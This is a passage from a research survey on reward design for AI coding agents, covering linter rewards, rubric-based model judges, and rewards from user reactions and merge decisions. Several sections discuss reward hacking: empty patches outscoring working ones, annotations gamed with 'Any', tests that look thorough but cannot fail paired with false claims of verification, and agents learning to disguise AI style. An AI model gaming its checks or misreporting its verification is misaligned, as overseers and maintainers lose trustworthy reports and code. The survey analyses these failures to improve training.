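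Tests measured this gain, so it doesn't depend on Pylint's assessment of the code. But a reward that checked only whether the output contained code in the right format reached 65.2%, so Pylint's findings probably explain little of the improvement. On two other benchmarks, the Pylint reward beat the test reward by less than one percentage point. These results measure whether the code works, so they don't show whether it became easier to read.

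### Rewards for quality and tests together

After the collapse, Yao and colleagues developed REAL, which combines both kinds of reward:

reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

Quality is 1 if the analyser finds no defect and 0 otherwise, and α sets its weight. Code that doesn't run gets −1. For security, the analyser traces whether unchecked user input can reach a sensitive operation such as a database query. For maintainability, REAL uses MyPy, which checks whether a Python program is consistent in how it declares and uses data types, such as text and numbers.

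The researchers compared several rewards on 519 programming problems. These are the results for their largest model, which has 7 billion parameters:

| Reward | Passed the tests | No MyPy problems | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Quality only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Both (REAL) | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

Training on tests left the MyPy results almost unchanged. Adding the quality term improved them greatly without reducing correctness. In this case, even the quality-only reward did little harm. But with the smallest model, that reward cut the share of programs that passed the tests from about 20% to 4.4%, while 99.8% had no MyPy problems.

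As Kadam points out, REAL's researchers evaluated it with the same analysers that supplied the reward. The gain is real in the sense that MyPy finds fewer problems, but it covers a narrow part of maintainability. One thing MyPy checks for is missing type declarations, which Python programmers often leave out:

```python
def to_celsius(f):                  # MyPy can report this
def to_celsius(f: float) -> float:  # and accepts this
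```

Much of the rise could come from learning to add type annotations. These help readers, but a model could also pass MyPy's checks by declaring everything as `Any`, which allows every type and so gives readers no information.

REAL's comparison on database queries is better evidence of the effect of rewarding tests alone. The task was to write programs that query a database without letting an attacker insert commands. After training on tests alone, the largest model passed the tests on 74 of 85 tasks, up from 55, but the number of programs that the analyser considered safe fell from 75 to 5. This model had never trained against the analyser, so training didn't reward it for fooling the analyser. Pasting the user's input straight into the query may be an easy way to pass the tests. This weakness is a functional defect that a test with malicious input could expose, but the drop shows that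 training on tests can make a property they miss much worse.

Liu and colleagues did check their model with other measurements. They trained it first on examples that taught it written security rules, and then with reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark and how it judges the code | Before training | After learning the rules | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval: CodeGuru, as in training | 64.9% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
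| CodeLMSec: CodeQL, a different analyser | 39.6% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
| CWEval, Python tasks: CodeQL and tests | 48.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |

The improvement carried over to a second analyser, so the model didn't just learn CodeGuru's quirks. But reinforcement learning added nothing on CWEval, the one benchmark where the code also had to work. All the CWEval scores in the paper are multiples of 4%, which suggests the benchmark has only 25 tasks, so the rise from 48% to 52% may be a single task. An earlier method, SafeCoder, scored 97.9% on CodeLMSec, which doesn't require working code, but only 20.0% on CWEval, less than half the untrained model's score.

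Kadam also ran a new experiment with two versions of Google's Gemma 4. The reward required a program to pass its tests and have no analyser findings. The headline result is that the trained models had 13.6 and 14.9 fewer maintainability issues per 1,000 lines. However, this compares the best of four attempts by a trained model with a single attempt by an untrained one. Kadam's other figures allow a fairer comparison:

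| Issues per 1,000 lines | Untrained, one attempt | Trained, one attempt | Untrained, best of four | Trained, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 | 23.7 | 19.2 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 | 20.2 | 20.7 | 14.0 |

Given the same number of attempts, trained models produced 3 to 9 fewer issues per 1,000 lines than untrained ones. Generating four programs with an untrained model and keeping the one with the fewest analyser findings reduced issues by about as much.

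The issue counts also use the same kind of analyser findings as the reward. On more independent measures, the benefit over the untrained model's best of four outputs nearly disappears. Complexity didn't clearly change. A model judge's rating rose by 0.03 points out of 5 for one model and 0.17 for the other. People rated the trained models' code 0.07 points higher, with a margin of error of 0.26, so a modest real improvement is possible.

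Human ratings had closely tracked the issue count across 440 sampled programs (correlation −0.81). A measurement can therefore rank programs much as people do and still improve much faster than human ratings once a model trains on it. Kadam measured maintainability on small programming and editing tasks, which rarely raise questions about a project's design.

### Adding scores or multiplying them

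How the reward combines tests and quality determines whether an empty patch can win. Take a working patch of quality 0.4, a working patch of quality 0.9 and an empty patch of quality 1.0 that fails the tests. Let pass be 1 or 0, and let λ be the weight on quality. Adding the two gives

reward = pass + λ × quality

The first patch earns 1 + 0.4λ and the empty one earns λ, so the empty patch earns more when λ exceeds 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67. It earns more than even the better working patch when λ exceeds 10. Under pass × quality, the three patches earn 0.4, 0.9 and 0, so the empty patch never earns more than a working one of positive quality.

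REAL's formula is also a sum. An empty program that runs without error earns α, while a working program with one defect earns 1 − α, so the empty program gets the higher reward whenever α is above 0.5.

Multiplying also has a drawback, which appears when GRPO compares the three patches as a group. The table gives each patch's reward, with its GRPO score in brackets.

| Reward | Working, quality 0.4 | Working, quality 0.9 | Empty, quality 1.0 |
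|---|---|---|---|
| pass | 1 (+0.71) | 1 (+0.71) | 0 (−1.41) |
| pass + 2 × quality | 1.8 (−0.93) | 2.8 (+1.39) | 2.0 (−0.46) |
| pass × quality | 0.4 (−0.09) | 0.9 (+1.27) | 0 (−1.18) |
| pass × (1 + 0.5 × quality) | 1.2 (+0.50) | 1.45 (+0.90) | 0 (−1.40) |

The plain product slightly discourages the first patch even though it works. The last formula gives every working patch a base reward plus a bonus for quality, so in this group it encourages both working patches, the better one more strongly.

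The difference between sums and products matters most on hard tasks. Suppose all eight attempts in a group fail. Seven are real attempts with quality 0.5, and one is an empty patch with quality 1.0. Under the sum, the real attempts get 0.5λ and the empty patch gets λ. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which is also proportional to λ, so λ cancels out. The empty patch scores +2.65 and the others −0.38 at any positive λ, so making the quality term small doesn't prevent this. Under the product, all eight get 0 and the model learns nothing from the task.

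Groups of attempts that teach the model nothing are safer than groups that teach it to give up, but they waste computing time. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that 40 to 50% of groups could be uninformative at the start of one run that rewarded both correctness and speed, mostly because every attempt had failed. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) describes a way to reduce the waste. Its developers first trained the model on the share of tests passed, then added a reward for efficient algorithms that applied only when a program passed every test. Masud and colleagues also recommend checking correctness first in code generation and repair, and counting other scores only if the code passes.

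A quality term is also useful when all eight attempts pass, because the test reward alone then gives no training signal. But GRPO magnifies small differences here too. If seven working patches have a quality of 0.90 and one has 0.91, perhaps because it has one fewer linter warning, that patch gets an advantage of +2.65. Rounding the quality score would turn such trivial differences into ties.

None of these formulas helps if the tests have gaps. GenProg's typical patch, which deleted a feature that no test covered, would count as working and score very well on size and complexity. A quality bonus would then favor the wrong patch more than tests alone do.

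### Which complaints the measurements can handle

Automatic measurement works best when the same rule applies wherever a pattern appears, as with unsafe database queries, unused variables and regular expressions that become extremely slow on certain inputs. A linter can also show exactly where each problem is. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) uses this to assign a linter's findings to individual tokens, so that the model can learn which part of its code caused the problem. Formatting is also easy to measure, but there is less reason to train on it because a formatting tool can fix most of it after the agent has finished.

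Complaints about design are much harder to measure automatically. Kadam cites a study in which models revised code to remove CodeQL's warnings, and reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that passed CodeQL's checks.

Tidy code can also be unnecessary. In the stdlib task, the agent could have given its `findAllBreaks` function a clear name, full documentation and low complexity, and no linter would have flagged it. A penalty on lines changed would have favoured a shorter version, but wouldn't have shown that the library already had a function for counting characters.

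## Rubrics and model judges in the reward

A language model could have searched stdlib, found its existing function for counting characters, and written a criterion such as "uses the existing counting function". A second model could then check every patch against it. A list of such criteria, often weighted, is called a rubric, and the model that applies it is called a model judge. In principle, any complaint a reviewer can put into words can become part of the reward this way, but the published rubrics for coding agents mostly grade other things.

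### From criteria to a reward

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, split the job between two models. The first, usually Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads the issue, explores the old code for up to 30 turns and writes about 20 criteria. It can read the project's existing tests, but not the hidden tests, the reference patch or the project's stored history. Each criterion has a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential) and belongs to one of four categories:

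- File change: the edits are small and in the right place.
- Spec alignment: the patch does what the issue asks.
- Integrity: the patch doesn't weaken tests or make sweeping unrelated changes.
- Runtime: the program should behave properly when it runs.

The second model, GPT-5, reads the issue, the rubric and the finished patch. It marks each criterion 1 or 0 without running any code, and the patch's score is

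s = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

One of the paper's examples comes from Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Users could place a small chart inside a larger one, but the program crashed if they then saved the picture with tight margins. To position the small chart, Matplotlib needs a renderer (the component that draws the picture), and in this case it didn't have one. A patch written by the model Qwen3-32B gets around the problem like this, in simplified form:

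```python
if renderer is None:
    return box_of_size_zero
```

The patch passes all the benchmark's tests because the crash is gone. But Matplotlib now lays out the saved picture as if the small chart took up no space, so the chart no longer ends up in the right place.

The rubric for this task has 22 criteria. The table gives six of them in plain words. The weights and marks are made up for illustration.

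| Criterion | Weight | Mark for the zero-size box |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the crash in the bug report | 3 | 1 |
| Keeps the small chart's position and size correct | 3 | 0 |
| Sets the locator's `figure` before measuring the chart | 2 | 0 |
| Changes only the one method at fault | 2 | 1 |
| Doesn't weaken existing tests | 1 | 1 |
| Adds no unnecessary imports | 1 | 1 |

The patch meets criteria worth 7 of the 12 points, so it scores 0.58. The second criterion catches a real fault that the tests missed. The third is more doubtful, because a patch could fix the crash properly without setting `figure`, by fetching a renderer from the chart and passing it on. That patch would score only 10 ÷ 12 = 0.83. This criterion has the same weakness as OpenAI's narrow tests, which require one particular way of solving the problem.

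Raghavendra and colleagues used their scores only to choose among finished patches. To train on such scores, developers have to combine them with the test result. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, use this rule, where γ is a number between 0.5 and 1:

- If the tests fail, reward = (1 − γ) × s.
- If the tests pass, reward = γ + (1 − γ) × s.

Applied to the Matplotlib task with γ = 0.6, the rule gives these rewards:

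| Patch | Tests | Rubric score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper fix that sets `figure` | Pass | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Proper fix by the other route | Pass | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Zero-size box | Pass | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Small, tidy edit that doesn't stop the crash | Fail | 0.33 | 0.13 |

The main danger of adding a rubric score to the test reward is that a high rubric score could lift a failing patch above a passing one. That can't happen here, because a passing patch always gets at least 0.6 and a failing one at most 0.4.

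The guarantee matters only when a group contains both passing and failing patches. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, GRPO cancels γ just as it cancels the weight on a quality term. In these groups, the judge alone determines which attempts training reinforces, so a high γ doesn't limit the harm from a bad judge.

### Rubrics for the agent's work

Raghavendra and colleagues showed their judge only the final patch, partly because earlier research had found that an agent's written reasoning can sway a judge too much. Four other designs grade how the agent worked.

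Han and colleagues write a new rubric for each task. It lists the files and functions the agent should look at, the kind of edit it should make and a reasonable number of steps. The agent also gets credit for finding the fault, editing and checking in that order. A model trained to rank attempts then scores everything the agent did from start to finish.

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four criteria for every task, each worth 25%: following a set workflow, gaining useful information, planning ahead, and avoiding errors. As the agent works, the agent proposes several next steps and the judge picks one, rather than supplying a reward directly. The researchers keep the finished runs that pass the tests and train the model to imitate them.

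*Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that scores seven things. The fix itself counts for 15% of the total. The other six make up 85% and cover how the agent checked its own work, such as whether it wrote a test that reproduces the bug and whether it reacted properly when a check failed.

In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) stop each attempt after 40 steps and have a judge score the work so far. In their training experiment, this score replaces the test result.

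Grading how an agent worked can separate attempts that tests score the same. When every attempt in a group fails, a judge can still score one that found the fault above one that never opened the right file. Peng and colleagues also point out that a test reward is the same for a fix the agent carefully verified and one it submitted after ignoring a failed check. Careful checking should leave fewer functional defects for maintainers to find.

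But maintainers receive the patch and usually never see the run. Under the weights in *Orchard*, suppose an agent tests excellently and submits the thirty-line fix for Django's usernames, and the judge gives it 0.2 for the fix and 1.0 for the checking. Its total is 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.85 × 1.0 = 0.88. Another agent tests hastily and submits Django's own two-line fix, which a maintainer would prefer. If it gets 1.0 for the fix and 0.5 for the checking, its total is 0.15 × 1.0 + 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.575.

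### What the judges improved

All five papers measured success by the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks on which the hidden tests passed. The table shows each paper's result for its largest model or best variant.

| Paper | What the judge's score did | Without the rubric | With the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Chose one of 16 finished patches | 50.2% | 54.2% |
| Han and colleagues | Added to the test reward | 61.1% | 63.5% |
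| Huang and colleagues | Selected runs to imitate | 36.6% | 42.6% |
| Peng and colleagues | Added to the test reward | 69.1% | 69.7% |
| Yao, Zeng and colleagues | Replaced the test reward | 49.7% | 51.6% |

(In the first row, the comparison is with a model that reads each patch and estimates whether it is correct. In the others, it is with training that used only test results.)

The improvements are consistent but mostly small. The gain in *Orchard* amounts to three of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The model solved 61.4% before any of this training, and training on tests alone produced nearly all of the improvement over that figure.

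Han and colleagues report that their smaller model solved 38.9% of tasks when trained with the rubric and 36.2% when trained on tests alone, a gain of 2.7 points. But both versions started from a model that already solved 37.8%, so training on tests alone made it slightly worse, and training with the rubric improved it by only 1.1 points.

Huang and colleagues report the largest gain, 6 points, but it comes from the best of four variants. The other three reached between 39.3% and 40.5%. The judge's input also included the reference patch, which helped it recognise steps towards the real solution, but outside a benchmark no such patch exists until someone has fixed the bug.

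Perhaps the most surprising result is from Yao, Zeng and colleagues, whose agent improved without receiving any test results during training. When two attempts had different test results, the judge ranked the more successful one higher only 60.9% of the time. Such a weak signal can still be useful if it is available more often than a signal from tests. When training used only tests, 34.3% of the groups of attempts gave the model nothing to learn from because every attempt in the group got the same result, whereas the judge declined to rank only 9.9% of groups. The reported margins of error, about one point on each figure, don't include variation between training runs, so a repeat might not reproduce the 1.9-point lead.

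Some of the papers also measured the agent's efficiency. Huang and colleagues' best variant reduced the share of tasks with avoidable errors from 32.7% to 27.8% and the average number of turns from 35.2 to 32.0. Han and colleagues report about 10% fewer tokens per issue. These are improvements in how efficiently the agent worked, but none of the five papers reports an independent measure of how maintainable the code was. If a rubric had made patches easier to maintain without fixing more bugs, the main measure in all five papers would have shown no improvement.

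One of these results also became much weaker when other researchers repeated the method with newer models. Raghavendra and colleagues had raised the success rate to 54.2%, from 39.6% for a patch picked at random. When Yao, Zeng and colleagues applied the same method to patches from Qwen 3.6 27B, it chose a working patch for 65.6% of tasks, compared with 64.5% for a random pick. On 88.8% of the tasks, two or more patches tied for the highest score. Qwen wrote its own criteria, which may have been worse than Claude's. The patches were also better to begin with, so more of them could meet every criterion.

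Ties also make a rubric less useful for training with GRPO. Yao, Zeng and colleagues reduced ties to 31.4% by letting the model see the competing attempts before it wrote the criteria, and the success rate rose to 69.4%. The same approach might suit rubrics for maintainability, because a model comparing eight working patches would have to look for differences in how they are written.

### Do judges notice what reviewers notice?

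The rubrics cover some of the most common reasons for rejecting patches. Criteria on spec alignment can catch incomplete fixes, and criteria on file changes can catch unnecessary edits. Raghavendra and colleagues also list objections they consider useful, including that a patch puts a fix in the wrong module or treats a symptom instead of its cause. They consider purely stylistic objections to be of little use. Treating symptoms is also one of the faults Lamb complained about in AI patches.

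In *Before the Rollout Ends*, quality that doesn't affect function is almost absent. Of 1,891 criteria, 48.2% concern the implementation, 29.0% checking, and 22.5% exploration and diagnosis. Only 0.3%, or about six criteria, concern other risks that are not functional. Some of the implementation criteria may touch on design, but the way the researchers built the training rubrics works against this:

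1. A strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compares earlier attempts at a task that did well on the tests with others that did badly, and writes criteria that seem to separate them.
2. The researchers keep the new criteria only if they bring the judge's rankings closer to the test results.
3. A search program then adjusts the weights to increase the agreement further, and gives most candidate criteria a weight of zero if there are many.

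A criterion about clear names would be kept only if attempts with clear names also tended to pass the tests. This method suits the researchers' goal of predicting test results early, but a judge built this way will tend to miss whatever the tests miss.

Commercial AI reviewers also seem to concentrate on function. A July 2026 study of CodeRabbit, an AI tool that comments on pull requests, found that 75.9% of its comments concerned function and 24.1% evolvability, roughly the reverse of the human ratio. The comparison is loose, because the human figures came mostly from code that had already passed some testing. A company may also want its tool to look for bugs and leave style to linters. Still, adding such a reviewer to the reward unchanged would mostly add another check on whether the code works.

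#### Agreement with maintainers

The five papers compare their judges with tests, and none reports how often a judge agrees with maintainers on whole patches. Agreement with tests can be quite high. In the study by Raghavendra and colleagues, the judge would score a randomly chosen passing patch above a randomly chosen failing one 88.6% of the time. But a judge that always agreed with the tests would add nothing except lower cost, so the important cases for maintainability are those where the two disagree.

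In a sample of 100 tasks, Raghavendra and colleagues examined patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. Of the criteria these patches failed, 54% were useful objections, most often that the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual case. The other 46% were redundant, too prescriptive or mistaken. Used as a reward, this rubric would penalise many working patches for bad reasons. The split is also uncertain because GPT-5, the original judge, also decided which objections were useful.

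When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rubric criteria, the projects' own human-written reference patches scored 0.82 on average, while Qwen3-32B's passing patches mostly scored between 0.85 and 1. The maintainers in METR's blind study, however, clearly preferred the reference patches. This gives some reason to doubt that the rubric measures what those maintainers cared about, although the two studies used different AI patches and Qwen3-32B probably passed mainly on the easier tasks. The reference patches often lost points on file changes, where the rubric could be stricter than the project had been about the location and extent of an edit.

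### The case for using judges

These shortcomings come largely from what researchers have asked judges to do. Developers can write criteria about duplicated code, misleading comments or a project's naming conventions, and a model can apply them to any patch. Unlike the structural checks by Zhu and colleagues, a judge could recognise a second parser regardless of which functions it uses.

A judge's score can also be traced to specific criteria, unlike the single number from a trained scoring model. If a patch loses points on the third criterion in the Matplotlib example, a developer can see that and delete the criterion.

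The cost is low enough for training. Raghavendra and colleagues paid about $0.25 to write each rubric and a third of a cent to grade each patch. Writing the rubric and grading 16 patches cost $0.29 per task, compared with $0.52 when the same model wrote tests instead. Grading is also fairly consistent. When GPT-5 marked 100 of Claude's criteria five times each, only two of them received different marks. (A judge can of course be consistently wrong.)

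Judges should get better as models improve, especially if a better model writes the rubrics. When Raghavendra and colleagues used the strongest models available to them to write rubrics instead of Qwen3-32B, the share of tasks solved rose from about 43% to 54%. The model that applied the rubrics mattered less, with results ranging from 52.6% for GPT-5-mini to 55.0% for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning effort. When the model that wrote them had only the issue and no access to the repository, results fell by 1.4 points for one agent and 4.0 for the other, because criteria such as "touches the right code path" were too vague to grade reliably.

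A judge can help train an agent that is better at programming than the judge is. Huang and colleagues used a judge that could solve 43% of the benchmark's tasks to train an agent that solved 48.0%. The agent improved to 50.6%, whereas training on runs selected only by tests left it at 46.8%. The judge had the reference patch, so the result doesn't show that a weak judge can assess a strong agent's work unaided.

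### How judges go wrong

A judge may reward traits that have nothing to do with quality, and length is a common example. When the Qwen Team tried judges on web interfaces, those that only read the source code rewarded length. Letting the judge interact with the live page helped. Longer source code can look more complete, but a judge that can click a button can check whether the button does anything.

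Interacting with a page is less useful for judging maintainability, because clicking doesn't reveal a duplicated function. A model has to read the code to judge that, and length can mislead it when it does.

GRPO magnifies a judge's slight biases just as it magnifies trivial differences in linter warnings. Suppose eight patches work equally well, four long and four short, and the judge gives the long ones 0.90 and the short ones 0.85. GRPO then gives each long patch an advantage of +1 and each short one −1, the same as if the long patches had passed the tests and the short ones had failed.

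Yao, Zeng and colleagues use a training method that reduces this effect. They subtract the group average but don't divide by the standard deviation, so the long and short patches would score only +0.025 and −0.025. They also discard groups in which the judge gives the attempts similar scores.

Agents can also learn to impress a judge. The judge in *Orchard* reads the agent's reasoning as well as its commands and their results, so an agent might write a test that looks thorough but could hardly fail, then report that it has verified the fix. To try to prevent this, Peng and colleagues require the judge to cite specific commands and outputs. During training, the judge's average score rose to 0.76, while the share of tasks solved rose from about 60% to a peak of 70.3%. Peng and colleagues conclude that the agent's checking improved, but the same judge supplied the reward, so part of the rise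 in its score may reflect checking that only looks better. This risk could grow as training continues, since Højmark and colleagues found that training can make a model more inclined to follow its grader's preferences.

Raghavendra and colleagues didn't train an agent on their rubrics, and they name reward hacking as one of the problems such training would raise. A judge that works well for choosing the best of 16 patches, when the agent isn't learning, may fail as a reward, because a training run gives the agent thousands of chances to learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

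The agent and the judge may also share blind spots. If both learned from similar code, the agent may add unnecessary argument checks and the judge may reward them as good practice. This would be hard to notice without outside review, because the two models would agree and the scores would look stable.

More data doesn't remove such errors. Yao, Zeng and colleagues work out what happens when training averages the judge's errors over many groups. If the errors are independent and point in no consistent direction, then over B groups

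typical error of the average = typical error in one group ÷ √B

Averaging over 100 groups reduces a judge's random mistakes to a tenth of their original size. It doesn't reduce a consistent preference for long or defensive code, because that preference skews the scores the same way every time. To find such a preference, developers have to compare the judge's verdicts with those of people who maintain the code.

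## Reviewers' decisions and users' reactions as reward

Developers could also take the reward from people directly. They wouldn't have to hire reviewers, because projects already store years of merge decisions and review comments, and coding tools can log what users do with an agent's work. Each kind of record can become a training score:

| Record | A simple score | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
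| Merge decision | 1 for merged, 0 for closed | Which part of the patch mattered, and who repaired it before the merge |
| Review comment and the revision that follows | The revised code ranks above the original | Whether the revision dealt with the comment |
| User's reaction to an agent's work | Positive for accepting it, negative for correcting or undoing it | Faults the user hasn't noticed |

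Merge decisions are easy to collect but crude. An agent may work on one pull request over several requests from a user, who may throw some of that work away. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, therefore also score each piece of work by its code survival:

survival = lines that remain in the merged patch ÷ lines the agent added or changed

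Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, the user complains, and the agent replaces 80 of them with 60 new ones. If the project merges the result, a reward based on the merge decision is 1 for both the original work and the revision. A reward based on the fraction of lines that survive into the merged code is 0.2 for the original work and 1.0 for the revision.

Wang and colleagues used such labels to train a critic, a model that reads a record of an agent's work and predicts whether it succeeded. Survival labels produced better critics than merge labels, even though only 4% of the 151,837 pieces of work had a survival label. Critics trained only on benchmark results did slightly worse than guessing on real work, ranking a successful piece above an unsuccessful one only 45 to 48% of the time. But survival isn't a measure of quality either, since a user who never reads the code will keep all of it.

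### Training on users' reactions

Users' reactions are easiest to score when a tool suggests the next few words of code. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a suggestion counts as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as rejected if the user does something else or waits ten seconds. Cursor, which makes a popular code editor, handles over 400 million requests a day and trains its suggestion model on which suggestions users accept and reject.

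People who work with an agent react in words, which are harder to score. The Qwen Team describes its method in *The Verification Horizon*:

1. Collect conversations between the company's senior software engineers and a coding assistant, and split them into rounds. A round is one user message and the assistant's full response.
2. Have a model read the user's next message and label the reaction positive, neutral or negative. "No, revert it" is negative. The model has to cite the user's words, and it chooses neutral when in doubt.
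3. Record separately whether the user's criticism was fair, because users sometimes blame an assistant that did what they asked.
4. Train the assistant on the labelled responses.

Excluding the opening task descriptions, 76.6% of the 535,737 labelled rounds were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Satisfied users mostly just move on to the next request. Execution errors and misunderstandings caused 77.7% of the negative reactions, so most complaints were about whether the assistant had done the job, not how maintainable its code was.

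The Qwen Team compared three ways of using the labels. Ordinary fine-tuning imitates every response equally. Reweighting imitates liked responses a little more (a weight of 1.2) and disliked ones a little less (0.8). The third method, Span-KTO, can also push the model away from a response. It uses the quantity

r = log(probability of the response under the model in training ÷ its probability before training)

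Training raises r for responses that users liked and lowers it for those they disliked, while the model imitates neutral responses as usual.

Span-KTO did best on all five benchmarks, three of which are versions of SWE-bench. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it raised the success rate from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.8% to 28.1% on Aone-bench, a private benchmark. On OctoBench, which tests whether agents follow instructions, the score rose from 62.3% to 67.4%, but simple reweighting reached 67.0%. These gains show that training on users' reactions can make an agent more capable, but none of the benchmarks measures whether its code is easier to maintain.

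A user may reject an hour's work over one wrong decision near the end, so discarding disliked responses can also discard a lot of good work. When the Qwen Team gave disliked responses a weight of zero, the average score on the three SWE-bench versions fell from 41.8% to 37.2%.

Cursor trains its agent, Composer, on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company collects users' reactions, updates the model, tests it and releases it again, as often as every five hours. In a comparison between versions, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. But feedback usually arrives within an hour of a suggested edit, so it may miss problems like a duplicated function, which might not trouble anyone for months.

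Tencent's method uses more of what the user did. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to produce the code that the user finally left in place, whether or not they accepted the first suggestion. The share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Some of that rise may have come from shorter suggestions, because another model first shortened the training examples so that a user could check each one in seconds.

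### A reward model trained on past changes

Instead of training on each reaction directly, developers can train a reward model, which learns from many human choices and then scores new code by itself. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026), in *Themis*, built one partly from old commits. They looked for commits that changed a single file, belonged to a merged pull request and had not been reverted. Classifiers and language models then picked out those with one clear purpose, such as improving readability. Each commit gives a pair of versions, and the model learns to score the new version above the old one:

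probability that the new version is better = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(new score − old score))

If the new version scores 1.4 and the old one 0.4, the model predicts with 73% probability that the project preferred the new version. Since it did, training pushes the two scores further apart.

The largest Themis model picked the preferred version in 87.6% of the test pairs on readability and maintainability, where guessing would get 50%. The best other reward model that Paul and colleagues tested got 75.5%. A smaller Themis model got 86.1%, but 62.3% when trained only on preferences about correctness. So training a model to judge correctness does little to help it judge maintainability.

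These results have three limitations. A model that sees one file can't notice that another file already contains the same function, which was the problem in the stdlib task. The test pairs came largely from the same kind of search as the training pairs, though from different projects and later dates. Paul and colleagues also used the model only to rank finished programs, so they haven't shown whether its scores stay reliable when an agent is trained to raise them.

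Records of finished changes can also be poor training data for models that help with work in progress. When GitHub first trained a model to suggest a programmer's next edit, it used internal pull requests, and the model was too cautious and tended not to edit unfinished code.

### How far reviewers agree

In METR's blind study, maintainers accepted only 68% of the patches their projects had once merged. If every such patch had a 68% chance of approval and reviewers decided independently, a majority of three would accept

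0.68³ + 3 × 0.68² × 0.32 = 76%

and a majority of five would accept 81%. But suppose that every reviewer would accept 68% of the patches and no reviewer would accept the rest. A panel of any size would then still accept 68%. One verdict per patch can't distinguish between these cases.

Some of the disagreement probably reflects legitimate differences in standards or taste rather than noise. A project may have raised its standards since it merged a patch, so both the old verdict and the new one were right at the time. When the Spoon developer kept two separate conditions because he found them more readable, he was choosing how code he maintains should look. A majority of outsiders might have voted the other way without being more correct.

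Noisy verdicts can still be useful for training. In METR's study, the acceptance rate was 68% for human reference patches and 39% for AI patches that passed the tests. If one patch of each kind is picked at random, the verdicts favour the human patch 41% of the time (0.68 × 0.61) and the AI patch 12% of the time (0.32 × 0.39), and otherwise they tie.

*Software Evolvability*, Mäntylä's 2009 doctoral thesis, measured agreement on more specific questions. Students judged whether Java methods had certain faults and whether the methods needed restructuring. The table gives their agreement as Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It also shows the share of the variation in their answers that simple code measurements could explain.

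| Judgement | Agreement (W) | Explained by measurements |
|---|---|---|
| The method is too long | 0.78 | Over 70% |
| The method takes too many parameters | 0.82 | Over 70% |
| The method relies too much on another class ("feature envy") | 0.24 | 9.8% |
| The method needs restructuring (two experiments) | 0.35 and 0.40 | 31.9% and 26.1% |

People agreed on the faults that a tool can count. They agreed much less on feature envy, which takes some thought about design to judge. The measurements also explained little of their answers on feature envy, partly because nothing can predict answers that vary so much. Human judgments are therefore least consistent on questions that tools measure poorly, which is where a training program most needs them.

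Larger panels would make the average judgement more reliable. If two people's judgements correlate at 0.35, the average judgements of two panels of ten would correlate at 10 × 0.35 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.35) = 0.84. But ten reviews for each of eight attempts at 1,000 tasks come to 80,000 reviews.

Averaging can also hide the best observations. In another of Mäntylä's experiments, a majority vote would have dismissed the two more advanced problems, because only two of the 36 students noticed each one. The students who did had at least four and a half years of work experience.

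A reviewer's relationship to the code may also affect their judgment of it. At one company, the two longest-serving developers, who had written much of the software, reported far fewer faults in it than their ten colleagues did. They may have been attached to their own work or have understood it better. Mäntylä warns that the difference could also be chance, since it rests on only two people.

### Rejections for reasons outside the code

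Adding more reviewers can't correct a bias they share, and merge decisions contain several such biases. Many rejections of agents' pull requests come without an explanation, and others happen because someone else had already made the change. A training program that scores every rejected pull request as 0 penalises all of that code.

It may also penalise code because of who sent it. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, collected 1,786 pull requests that maintainers of 76 projects had marked as "slop" or something similar. Projects merged 11 of them and typically closed the others within about six hours. These are some of the reasons that maintainers gave (a pull request can have several):

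| Reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| None given | 439 |
| Broke the project's rules on AI | 141 |
| Looked AI-generated, with no other reason | 117 |
| The author's profile, for example a new account that had opened many pull requests | 82 |
| Duplicated another open pull request | 76 |
| Didn't fix the underlying problem | 64 |
| Poor quality, with a specific fault pointed out | 36 |

Maintainers had good reason to act quickly, since they have limited time and much of this code was probably bad. But training an agent on rejections that say "looks AI-generated" would teach it to disguise its style. The sample contains only pull requests that maintainers had marked this way, so it doesn't show how common these reasons are among all rejections.

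A project's habits also affect whether it merges a pull request. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code and found that projects that had previously merged at most 40% of agents' pull requests accepted 33% of the fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. No measured property of the fix made as much difference. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) similarly found that attributes of the submitter explained more about merging than any other group of features, for both people's and agents' pull requests.

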